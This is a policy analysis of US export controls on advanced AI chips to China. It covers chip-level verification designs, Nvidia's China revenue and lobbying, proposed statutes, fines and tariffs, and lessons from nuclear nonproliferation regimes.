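The RAND report also proposed a "fixed set", in which each chip communicates at high speed only with a specific group of other chips. Unlike the link-speed limit of October 2022, a fixed set would allow fast connections but limit the number of chips they link.

A fixed set of 256 chips like those DeepSeek used would take about 456 days to complete the 2.8 million chip-hours of the V3 training run. If training methods became three times as efficient, the same set would take about five months, so the set would have to shrink over time, like any other compute ceiling.

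Owners could also train one model across several sets connected by slower links. In 2024, the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters across three continents, though it was far smaller than the leading models. A fixed set also does little to limit the use of finished models, since many copies can run separately.

The limit could be made permanent at the factory, with no key for anyone to hand over. This would help the limit on chips already sold withstand political pressure, although officials could still license new chips without it. But the limit removes a feature that ordinary customers pay for, so chipmakers would resist applying it to anyone who could buy a normal chip.

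The most ambitious designs would let a developer prove what its chips had done without revealing its data or model. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests that chips occasionally record a model's weights during training. The developer would later give an inspector a transcript of the run, and the inspector would repeat small parts of the training to check that the records matched. This could confirm, for example, that a company had stayed under an agreed limit on training compute.

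*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) proposes a design, FlexHEG, that combines monitoring and enforcement. A separate "guarantee processor" would track how the owner used the AI chip and check that use against agreed rules. An enclosure would protect both the processor and the chip from tampering. The design would be open for inspection, and the parties could update the rules. A companion paper describes technical options ranging from firmware changes to a custom processor directly on the chip's data path.

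Open designs matter because the system is meant partly for agreements between rivals. Neither China nor the United States would accept a secret monitor designed by the other, but each could examine a shared design and check samples of the hardware. The rules would also need an agreed procedure for updates. If one government could change them alone, the mechanism would give the others no assurance, but if every government had to agree, the rules could become outdated as quickly as a fixed threshold.

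The FlexHEG papers describe designs and do not report results from finished chips. Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) argued in the CNAS report *Secure, Governable Chips* that leading chips already had much of the necessary functionality, but that it would need hardening against owners who wanted to defeat it. These designs are therefore a poor basis for controls needed in the next year or two. They could be valuable later if the leading states agreed to limit AI development and needed to check each other's compliance.

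Proof of computation also has no effect unless somebody has the authority to demand it. A president could leave every chip's recording function in place and never ask a developer for the records. Giving a treaty body or an independent agency its own right to inspect would reduce that risk.

### Back doors, privacy and lost sales

Nvidia publicly objects that hackers and hostile states would exploit any hidden means of access or remote shut-off. Its chief security officer, David Reber, made this case in August 2025 in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from 1993 that would have given the government access to its users' calls. A researcher found a serious flaw in it the following year, and the government soon abandoned it.

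Reber was responding to pressure from both sides. American lawmakers wanted tracking, and on 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20. The agency pointed to the American proposals and to claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. The Chip Security Act was still only a bill, and Nvidia says the H20 had no such function, but the prospect of a mechanism was enough to give Beijing grounds for an inquiry.

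The inquiry is weak evidence that tracking reduces sales, because Beijing already had reasons to push its companies towards domestic chips. But a legal mandate for tracking would give Beijing a more plausible pretext for doing so.

The term "back door" covers several different things. A timing check that the maker discloses, and whose code outsiders can read, is not secret access and cannot stop a chip. Expiring licences are in effect a kill switch, even if nobody sends a shutdown command. The Clipper chip exposed the content of communications, so it is a closer precedent for mechanisms that inspect what a customer computes than for location checks.

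The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that even location checks would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips. Any new function adds some risk. Designers can limit it by having the chip start each exchange and send only a short signed message, so that it never has to accept commands from outside. Nvidia's customers already depend on firmware that only Nvidia can sign. A location check adds less to that dependence than the phrase "back door" suggests, although it would give the government a new reason to press Nvidia for more.

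The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that timing checks protect users and do not enable government surveillance. That is a fair description of the check alone, which needs little more than a chip's identity and a reply time. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how busy chips are and how they connect to each other, and Nvidia could learn a good deal about a customer's business from this data. *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026), a German guide to the new requirement, covers what cloud tenants should clarify about the data. Congress could resolve most of these privacy concerns by limiting a compulsory check to identity, location and signs of tampering, and making any other data collection optional.

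The objection most likely to sway an administration is that verification would reduce sales. Foreign buyers worry about American control even when no kill switch exists. In March 2025, rumours spread in Europe that Washington could disable F-35 fighters, which the Pentagon denied. Portugal's defence minister was already questioning a purchase of the jets because American policy had become unpredictable.

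Buyers accept some remote control when they have few alternatives. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded, and TSMC has kept buying them. Nvidia's position outside China is nearly as strong as ASML's. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia. He said the new rules were time-consuming for honest customers, but that he would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval for chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

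Buyers will probably tolerate a location check, and it is cheap enough to apply to every exported AI chip. Expiring licences would frighten many of them, so drafters should reserve these for buyers who would otherwise get no advanced chips. Those buyers are no worse off if they refuse the licence, and if they accept, Washington can still limit the chips' use after they arrive.

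## Changing what chipmakers gain from selling

Statutes and location checks limit what a chipmaker can sell, but they do not reduce the profit it would make if the limits disappeared. While that profit is large, the company will keep pressing for repeal, and some of its resellers will risk smuggling. Several proposals are meant to change these incentives directly. Their effect would depend on how much chipmakers now earn from China.

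### What China is worth to Nvidia

China's share of Nvidia's revenue has more than halved since 2024. The figures below come from Nvidia's filings, which sort revenue by where its direct customers are headquartered.

| Period | Revenue from China (including Hong Kong) | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion ($6.3 billion a quarter) | 19% |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $9.7 billion | 22% |
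| Quarter to July 2025 | $4.0 billion | 9% |
| Half-year to January 2026 | $6.0 billion ($3.0 billion a quarter) | 5% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $4.6 billion | 6% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | $7.9 billion | 8% |

Nvidia used to count revenue by billing address. By that measure, its revenue from China rose from $2.5 billion in the three months to April 2024 to about $5.5 billion in the three months to January 2025.

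Total sales to Chinese customers overstate what Chinese AI companies buy. They include products such as gaming cards, and a Chinese manufacturer may build Nvidia's chips into servers for customers elsewhere. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia shipped no Hopper data-centre chips to China and still took in $4.6 billion from Chinese customers.

The H20 ban is a better guide to how much a new control can cost a chipmaker. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the licence requirement arrived, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supply orders it no longer needed (Nvidia, 2025). According to Alpha Spread's summary of the earnings call, Nvidia was also unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s, and its managers put the Chinese market for AI chips at $50 billion.

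Licensed H200 sales have brought in much less. They were still negligible in the quarter to July 2026, and Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for unsold stock. Sales of licensed Hopper chips reached $2.4 billion in the following quarter (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*), but that was only 2 per cent of total revenue.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and then also its interim chief executive, told investors that the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper products to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia forecasts $130 billion in revenue for the quarter to January, assuming none from data-centre chips in China. The forecast does not rule out sales, since Nvidia made the same assumption in August, partway through the quarter in which it sold $2.4 billion of these chips there.

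### Why restraint is cheap for now

Nvidia cannot make enough chips to meet demand outside China. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), citing S&P Global Market Intelligence, lists manufacturing capacity, advanced packaging and memory as the bottlenecks. A chip made for China therefore often takes the place of one that a buyer elsewhere would have bought.

The Institute for Progress estimated, as noted earlier, that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s. If an H200 sold for $30,000 and a B200 for $40,000 (round figures for illustration), either batch would bring in $3 billion. If production costs a quarter of revenue, as it does for Nvidia overall, selling the B200s in the United States would leave a profit of $2.25 billion. Selling the H200s to China would leave $1.5 billion, because Nvidia would also have to pay a 25 per cent tariff.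 Nvidia would therefore earn $750 million less by selling to China.

When supply catches up, Nvidia can make both batches, so refusing the Chinese order means giving up the whole $1.5 billion. Refusing to sell the 890,000 H200s that the January 2026 rule would allow means giving up about $13 billion. Nvidia's current restraint is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave in two years.

Nvidia is preparing to make many more chips. Its commitments to buy components and factory capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), and its earlier reports. Nvidia's forecast margin for the current quarter implies production costs of about $37 billion, so the October commitments equal more than ten quarters of spending at that rate.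 This is reasonable if sales grow as fast as Nvidia expects, and in August it was forecasting 70 per cent growth for the next fiscal year, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B*. If sales fall short, Nvidia will still have to pay its suppliers and find buyers for the chips.

Nvidia has also promised to support some of its customers. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an Ohio campus that will run its chips for OpenAI. Separately, it has committed $36 billion to cloud services from smaller providers, which can sell that capacity to others if they find a better price. A slump in AI spending would leave Nvidia with both unsold chips and larger bills, which would make the Chinese market very attractive.

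Older chips could become surplus even without a slump. Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, started shipping this autumn and uses a newer TSMC process. As American buyers move to it, Blackwell production lines will free up, though memory may stay scarce. On 1 December, Trump already suggested that he was not against selling Blackwell to China once newer chips arrived, and said that Nvidia's next products would make it obsolete "fairly soon" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*). Lobbying could be much stronger than it is today by mid-2028, when the proposed 18-month ban would end.

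### Lobbying, declared and undeclared

Nvidia disclosed spending about $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024. Senator Jim Banks put the cost of its 2025 campaign against his bill at $5 million, which would be almost eight times as much. Disclosure forms list the bills a company lobbied on but not the amount spent on each, so they can't be used to confirm his figure.

Either sum is tiny for Nvidia, which takes in $5 million in under six minutes at the rate it reported for the quarter to October. Making lobbying more expensive would achieve little. In September, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies were still pressing the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill.

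Some campaigning leaves no official record. In January 2026, about a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer, Brad Parscale and Ryan Fournier, attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act. In several posts, they claimed that the Republican bill would let Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, approve chip sales to China. Two posts had the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI", which suggests that somebody had supplied the text.

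According to Khawam, the publication Model Republic found that several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had previously run undisclosed paid campaigns. Model Republic noted that Nvidia stood to lose billions from the bill but did not identify a funder. Brian Mast, the bill's sponsor, blamed Nvidia in a post that accused Huang of using "paid minions" but gave no evidence.

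The campaign did not change the committee's vote, which was almost unanimous a few days later. But it exposed a gap in federal lobbying disclosure law, which covers contacts with officials but not payments to people who post about a bill. Congress could require firms that organise such campaigns to report their clients, which would make anonymous funding riskier for every side.

### First call for American buyers

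The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act was an attempt to use the chip shortage as an export control. Banks sponsored it with Elizabeth Warren, and the Senate included it in the defence bill it passed in October 2025.

The act would have applied to exports of advanced AI chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. To get a licence, a seller would have had to certify that American buyers had been able to claim the chips first, that it had no backlog of American orders, and that the export would not delay future ones. It also could not have offered foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones. The act would also have made it easier for trusted American companies to send chips to their own data centres abroad.

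Chip buyers such as Microsoft and Amazon had good reason to support the act, which would have moved them ahead of Chinese customers in the queue. Microsoft endorsed it publicly, and Amazon's cloud division reportedly told Senate staff in private that it agreed. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, also backed it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared chip sales to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Google and Meta did not take a public position.

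Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve other countries, and that the act would solve a problem that did not exist. Huang told reporters that the act would harm the United States even more than the AI Diffusion Rule. David Sacks opposed it, and White House officials asked Congress to leave it out of the defence bill. Negotiators published the final bill without it on 7 December 2025, and Trump announced the next day that he would allow H200 sales.

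BIS then borrowed part of the idea for its January 2026 rule, in the condition that H200 exports must not delay American orders.

The GAIN AI Act had a serious weakness as a control on China because its effect depended on the supply of chips. During a shortage, American buyers nearly always have orders waiting, so an honest seller could hardly ever make the required certification, and the act would come close to a ban. Once supply caught up, the backlog would disappear and the act would permit almost any sale, just when Nvidia had the most to gain from selling to China. A drafter could combine the priority rule with a fixed limit on quantity, so that some restriction remained after the shortage ended.

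Compliance with the act would also have been difficult to check, because Nvidia decides how to divide its memory and factory capacity among products. If American buyers ordered no H200s because they wanted Blackwell chips, Nvidia could report no H200 backlog even while H200 production was slowing Blackwell production.

The political idea behind the act was better, because it gave some of the largest American companies a commercial reason to defend an export control, while most controls only create opponents. That coalition was not strong enough to overcome White House opposition in 2025, but chipmakers will find it harder to claim that a limit is bad for American technology if their biggest customers support it.

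Supporters of the new bills now cite Huang's apparent change of mind, but the evidence for it is weak. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks said that Huang was now "for" the bill Nvidia had lobbied against, and Faisal reports that Huang did not recall the comment. The principle in Huang's written statement, that America should get the best chips first, is close to the idea behind the GAIN AI Act. But the statement endorses no bill, and ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) described him the day before the hearing as standing firm on selling to China. Huang promised that Nvidia would comply with whatever policy the government set, but he did not promise to stop lobbying to change it.

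### Fines against profits

Under current law, a seller's liability when somebody else diverts a chip depends mostly on what the seller knew. BIS defines knowledge broadly to include being aware that diversion is highly probable and deliberately avoiding the facts. In testimony that closely followed this test, Huang said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting" them. Investigators would need to prove otherwise, and a company that asks its customers few questions leaves investigators less evidence.

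Congress could fine a chipmaker a set amount for each of its chips found in a forbidden country, whether or not it knew about the diversion. This would give Nvidia a strong reason to choose its distributors carefully, but it would also punish the company for a crime committed by strangers, perhaps years after an honest sale. A milder option would be a deposit on each chip, refunded to the exporter once the chip had passed location checks for a few years.

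The size of the penalty matters less than it seems, because few smugglers expect to be caught. For a seller who cares only about money:

Expected gain = profit − (chance of being caught × fine)

The seller breaks even when the chance of being caught equals the profit divided by the fine.

BIS's settlement with Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, shows how large a fine is realistic. Seagate sold Huawei about $1.1 billion of drives in breach of the foreign direct product rule, after its two main competitors had stopped selling to Huawei. In 2023 it agreed to pay $300 million, about 27 per cent of those sales, whereas the legal maximum is usually twice the value of the transaction.

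Suppose a company knowingly sells a $400,000 AI server to a front for a Chinese buyer. A fine at Seagate's rate would be about $109,000, and the legal maximum would be $800,000. The table compares a seller that earns Nvidia's gross margin of 75 per cent with a server maker that keeps 10 per cent.

| Seller's margin | Profit on the server | Chance of being caught needed to wipe out the profit, at Seagate's rate | The same, at the legal maximum |
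|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $300,000 | Even certain detection would not be enough | 38% |
| 10% | $40,000 | 37% | 5% |

With a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the seller with the higher margin would make a profit of $300,000 and face an expected fine of at most $80,000. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed 7.5 times the price of the server, which is almost four times the legal maximum. The server maker is much easier to deter, so larger fines would work better on companies that assemble and resell the chips than on the designer.

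Seagate's margin was lower than Nvidia's. BIS said Seagate's fine was more than twice its estimate of the company's net profit on the drives. But a company that knew these terms in advance would still expect to profit if it thought its chance of being caught was well under one in two. Seagate could also pay the fine over five years.

The formula leaves out several deterrents. People who smuggle chips can go to prison, and a company can lose its right to export. Investors may also sell its shares. ABC News reported that Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion in market value since its peak in October, although some of that probably had other causes. A board that remembers November 2026 may be more careful than the formula predicts. Nvidia has since created a chief compliance officer role and a board committee on national security and export controls.

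Penalties large enough to ruin a company have their own political weakness, because a president can bargain over them. In April 2018 BIS barred American companies from supplying the Chinese telecoms company ZTE for seven years, because it had broken an earlier settlement. ZTE had to stop its main operations within weeks. Xi Jinping raised the case with Trump, who said publicly that he wanted to help the company. In June BIS replaced the ban with a $1 billion fine. Nvidia would be even harder to punish this way, because most American AI developers depend on its chips.

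Raising the chance of being caught would therefore deter sellers more than raising the fine. If location checks increased that chance from 5 to 40 per cent, the existing maximum fine would deter even a seller with Nvidia's margin, provided BIS imposed it.

### Paying people to report smuggling

Employees and business partners often know about a diversion long before officials do. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in 2025. It would have BIS pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their reports lead to. On a $300 million fine like Seagate's, that would be $30 million to $90 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission has run a similar scheme since 2011 and paid out more than $2 billion.

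The scheme costs little, and informants can report things a location check cannot detect, such as who really controls a buyer. But tips are useful only if somebody investigates them, and BIS is short of staff. Many of the best witnesses work in Singapore or Malaysia, where American protection against dismissal or prosecution would not help them much.

An administration that did not want to enforce the controls could also ignore the tips. Congress could guard against that by letting an informant take a case to court when officials decline to act, as the False Claims Act already does for fraud against the government. This safeguard would be imperfect, because the Justice Department can still ask a judge to dismiss such a case, and a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that private suits of this kind are unconstitutional. But it would be one of the few ways to enforce a control even when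 the administration is reluctant to do so.

### Easier sales for verified chips

Chipmakers might accept verification more readily if they benefited from it. The 2025 text of the Chip Security Act called for the Commerce Department to recommend where tracking could justify more flexible export rules. For example, a cloud company in Malaysia whose chips had passed location checks might receive a licence in two weeks, or not need one, while other buyers waited for months. Nvidia's new requirement that foreign neoclouds install Fleet Intelligence would then become a selling point instead of a burden.

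This trade makes the controls more durable because customers with verified chips would want to keep the system. Repeal would bring back slower licensing or let less careful competitors catch up with them. The danger is that companies would then lobby over what counts as verified. If BIS accepted a customer's own inventory as proof, the customer would still get easier licensing even though the protection was gone. A statute should therefore define the technical test before it offers easier licensing, and automatically withdraw that licensing from any buyer whose chips stop responding.

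Easier licensing should not extend to buyers in China. Location checks can show that a chip is where it should be, but not how its owner uses it, which is the concern with chips sold there lawfully.

### Buying what China would have bought

Governments could also make up for lost sales by supporting purchases elsewhere. A July 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to help American companies export AI "packages" of chips, software and services, partly through loans and guarantees. During a shortage, chipmakers already have plenty of other customers. Replacing China's demand would matter most in a glut, but doing so could be extremely expensive. Matching a $50 billion market would cost more than 250 times BIS's annual budget.

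A narrower version would cover only the stock that a new control leaves unsold. When the government banned the H20, it could have offered to buy the unsold chips at cost and lend them to universities. The $4.5 billion charge is a rough guide to what that would have cost. The offer would have to cover only chips and orders that existed before the government announced the control, so that sellers couldn't build up stock to claim the money.

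Voters might reasonably ask why they should compensate a company that earned $65 billion in the latest quarter, and Nvidia might still have lobbied. Compensation would be easier to defend for ASML and its suppliers, whose governments the United States needs to persuade.

### The Treasury's share

The Trump administration has instead let chipmakers sell to China and taken a share of the revenue.

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from Chinese sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip, in return for export licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. BIS never wrote the arrangement into a published rule, and Nvidia sold very few H20s under it because Beijing discouraged companies from buying them.

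For the H200, Trump raised the share to 25 per cent and called it a tariff, according to ABC News. Nvidia's licences require H200s to be inspected in the United States before they go to China. Most of the chips come from Taiwan, so Nvidia has to import them first and pays the tariff when they arrive. A presidential proclamation of January 2026 created the tariff under a law on imports that threaten national security. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported.

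#### The legal objections

The Constitution forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state, and courts have enforced this strictly. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it was based on the value of their cargo, not on their use of the harbour. The 15 per cent share was also based on the value of the sales and paid for no service.

The Export Control Reform Act also bars BIS from charging a fee in connection with a licence application. Critics say Congress meant to prevent licences available only to companies that promise a payment.

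The administration's best defence of the 15 per cent share is that the companies agreed to it, which would make it a contract rather than a tax. This argument is doubtful, because the government could then get around the constitutional ban on export taxes by refusing licences until exporters agreed to pay. The administration can also argue that the payment was due on sales, not on licence applications, and that chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China never left an American state, which may put them outside the ban. The White House admitted that August that the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details.

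The tariff avoids some of these problems because it applies to imports. But it creates a new one, because the inspected chips are then exported from an American state. In 1901 the Supreme Court struck down a stamp tax on export shipping documents, reasoning that Congress could not do indirectly what the Constitution forbids directly. The tariff looks like an indirect export tax because the government requires the chips to enter the country and mostly waives the tariff if they stay. It is also hard to see how importing chips for laboratory inspection on their way to China threatens American security. But courts have usually given presidents wide discretion over national-security tariffs.

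A court may never hear these arguments. Nvidia and AMD, which pay the charge, would be the natural plaintiffs, but they want the licences more than a refund.

#### A stake in the sales

A 25 per cent tariff cuts Nvidia's gross profit on $100 of H200 sales from about $75 to $50, unless it can pass the cost on to the buyer. Khawam reports that Beijing dislikes paying the tariff to its main adversary, and this may have held back orders. A 75 per cent tariff would remove nearly all the profit, so nobody would sell, and the tariff would work like a ban and raise no money.

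But the government now earns more when it licenses more. The $2.4 billion of Hopper sales in the quarter to October would have brought in up to $600 million, about three times BIS's annual budget. Filling the January cap at the assumed price of $30,000 per chip would bring in about $6.7 billion. That is only about 0.1 per cent of federal revenue, so the federal budget does not depend on it. The political value is larger, because a president can describe each sale as China paying the United States, and anyone who proposes a ban can expect to be asked how to replace the money.

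The Congressional Budget Office estimates how bills affect federal revenue, and a ban on profitable chip sales to China could count as a cost that sponsors have to offset. As long as Nvidia expects to sell nothing in China, the estimated cost should be close to zero, which is a practical reason to pass a ban before sales recover.

A short clause would remove the incentive by prohibiting BIS from making any licence depend on a payment to the government, whether a fee, a share of revenue or a tariff on goods that enter the country only to be re-exported. Exporters could still pay the cost of inspecting their chips. Officials would have to defend each sale to China on security grounds, without citing the revenue.

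## Do control regimes fail politically before they fail technically?

Some export control researchers think that a regime's members usually stop wanting to enforce it before its targets learn to do without the controlled goods. If they are right, designers of AI chip controls should worry more about governments weakening the controls in trade negotiations than about China learning to do without the chips.

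A control regime fails politically when member governments stop enforcing it to any real effect, whether they repeal it, waive it or ignore it. It fails technically when the target can make or find a substitute good enough for its purposes. The date of technical failure depends on those purposes. China might want a chip equal to Nvidia's best, or just enough chips of any kind to train a competitive model, and it could reach those goals years apart.

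Smuggling is hard to classify. A country that smuggles chips has not learned to do without them, and smuggling is a political failure only if governments could have stopped it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI compute. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Officials could have noticed that gap in their own trade statistics.

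### Who holds the view, and why

The view that control regimes fail politically first appears mostly in remarks about single cases. One of the analysts interviewed in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the United States could cut chip smuggling to negligible levels, and that doing so "only requires the political will". Perkovich (2006) wrote in *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?* that the rules against nuclear proliferation "had been switched on and off toward Pakistan as it served U.S. interests".

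Lind and Mastanduno (2025) come closer to a general theory in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. They argue from the history of CoCom, the Cold War export control regime, that control lists grow over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. But they also conclude that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, which gives some support to the view that regimes fail technically first.

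The best argument that control regimes fail politically first is that governments must decide again and again to keep a control in place. Every year their countries lose sales and they quarrel with allies, while the benefit is invisible because it consists of things that did not happen. If there is a one in five chance each year that some government abandons the control, the chance that it lasts eight years is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. For even odds of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to be about 8 per cent. The target may have to rebuild an entire supply chain, which can easily take more than eight years.

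However, the yearly risk may fall over time. Companies get used to old rules, so a ban that nobody has challenged for five years may be safer than a new one.

### Pakistan, India and Iran

The Symington Amendment of 1976 required the US government to withhold aid from countries that imported equipment for enriching uranium without full international inspection. Pakistan was an early target. Its prime minister had ordered a bomb programme in 1972, and in January 1976 the engineer A. Q. Khan returned from the Netherlands with blueprints for an enrichment plant.

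American allies were reluctant from the start. In November 1979 the US envoy Gerard Smith found "little enthusiasm" among British, French, Dutch and West German officials for the American position on Pakistan's nuclear programme, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. A month later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to support the Afghan resistance. In January 1980 the US defence secretary told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the issue aside for the time being.

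Documents in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* show that in 1985 some senators wanted to make aid to Pakistan depend on certification that it neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon. The White House backed a weaker version, the Pressler Amendment, which required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a device and that aid would reduce the risk of its getting one. Ronald Reagan made the certification in 1986, although the head of his arms control agency had warned that June that Pakistan's ruler "has lied to us again" about enrichment.

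The certifications continued every year until 1989. By Perkovich's account, Pakistan had achieved a basic weapons capability in 1987. George H. W. Bush acknowledged only in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, that he could no longer certify, and the United States imposed major sanctions.

In Pakistan, then, political will failed about seven years before the programme succeeded. But Perkovich doubts that any single decision could have stopped Pakistan, because its leaders were so determined to match India. Khan also had the blueprints before supplier governments had finished tightening their export rules. Washington stopped punishing Pakistan but, at least in the early 1980s, kept pressing other countries not to sell it parts, which American officials thought would delay the programme.

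India's case is mixed. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States and other suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1992 its members agreed to sell nuclear technology only to countries that accepted inspection of all their facilities. In 2008, at the urging of George W. Bush's administration, the group exempted India, which had by then tested several bombs. The rules had failed to prevent an Indian bomb, but they still restricted India's uranium supply so much that its power reactors were running at about half their capacity. The exemption let India import fuel. The suppliers gave up a control that was still working, because the United States wanted a partner in Asia.

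Iran is the clearest case for the view that control regimes fail politically first. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief, and international inspectors repeatedly confirmed its compliance. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and by 2021 it was enriching to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. A contributor to an ISSF roundtable, a discussion among historians of security policy, saw the withdrawal as a sign of how tempting it is to abandon commitments made by a president of the other party.

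The withdrawal may also have weakened later threats, because Iran held back and was sanctioned anyway. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) explains that sanctions deter a government only if it believes it can avoid them by holding back.

### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

These cases are famous because something went wrong. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections, took effect in 1970. Since then only India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa are known to have built their first weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its own. Israel probably already had some.

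Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) can keep its basic rule even when their diplomats fail for a decade to agree on a final document at its review conferences. The May 2026 conference ended in deadlock over Iran, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022, according to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026). *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) finds the members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Yet CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* counts only one withdrawal, by North Korea, in the treaty's first 50 years.

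It is harder to show that the treaty caused this restraint. Countries with no interest in the bomb were the most willing to sign, so members would have built fewer weapons even if the treaty had no effect. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* tallies 13 quantitative studies with differing results and asks whether statistics can settle the matter. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for countries choosing whether to join, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They attribute this partly to the treaty reducing uncertainty about what other countries are doing, which increases the consequences of cheating.

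Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that most researchers missed cases where sanctions worked, because a government that fears sanctions never starts a nuclear weapons programme and so never appears in the list of cases. Since the late 1970s, sanctions have deterred governments from starting programmes but have not stopped those already under way. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. South Korea and Taiwan gave up programmes they had already begun because both depended heavily on the United States.

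Pakistan had begun its nuclear programme before Congress passed the sanctions law, so on Miller's evidence sanctions would probably have failed even if Reagan had enforced them. Washington's leniency may have mattered less in Pakistan than its critics think, and it evidently did not persuade many other governments that they could build a bomb and escape punishment.

Political will seems to have mattered more than technology in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but this history doesn't fit the view that control regimes fail politically first. Many rich countries could have built a bomb decades ago. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that there are few nuclear states because most governments weighed the pros and cons and decided against building one. So for these rich countries the technical barrier failed first, and the regime survived because they did not want nuclear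 weapons.

AI chip controls lack two advantages that nuclear nonproliferation had. Governments and companies want advanced AI for ordinary commercial reasons, whereas a nuclear weapon has almost no civilian use. The United States also had more ways to discourage countries from seeking nuclear weapons, and Bell et al. (2023) list alliances, arms sales, civilian nuclear technology and sabotage among them. Chip controls withhold goods but offer a restricted country very little in return for restraint.

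### How long the chip controls could have mattered

Four American controls gave way in 2025. Three had lasted less than five months, and the fourth, the presumption against selling H200-class chips, had lasted 38 months. When controls fail technically depends mainly on Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips.

Huawei's 2026 flagship chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, according to a forecast by Venkat Somala of Epoch AI, updated in September 2026. Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says Huawei has brought the next chip forward by nine months, to the first quarter of 2027. If Huawei delivers, China will have a chip about as fast as the H100 more than four years after Washington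 restricted the H100. Trump agreed to sell the H200, which has the same processor, a little over a year before Huawei's chip is due, so the restriction did not last until China could match it.

The political view looks stronger once volume is taken into account. Somala expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, against 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia. That is less than 4 per cent, or 6 per cent at the far end of his range. Most other estimates are lower:

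- CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, gave 4 per cent of Nvidia's output for 2026 and 2 per cent for 2027, on assumptions that favoured Huawei.
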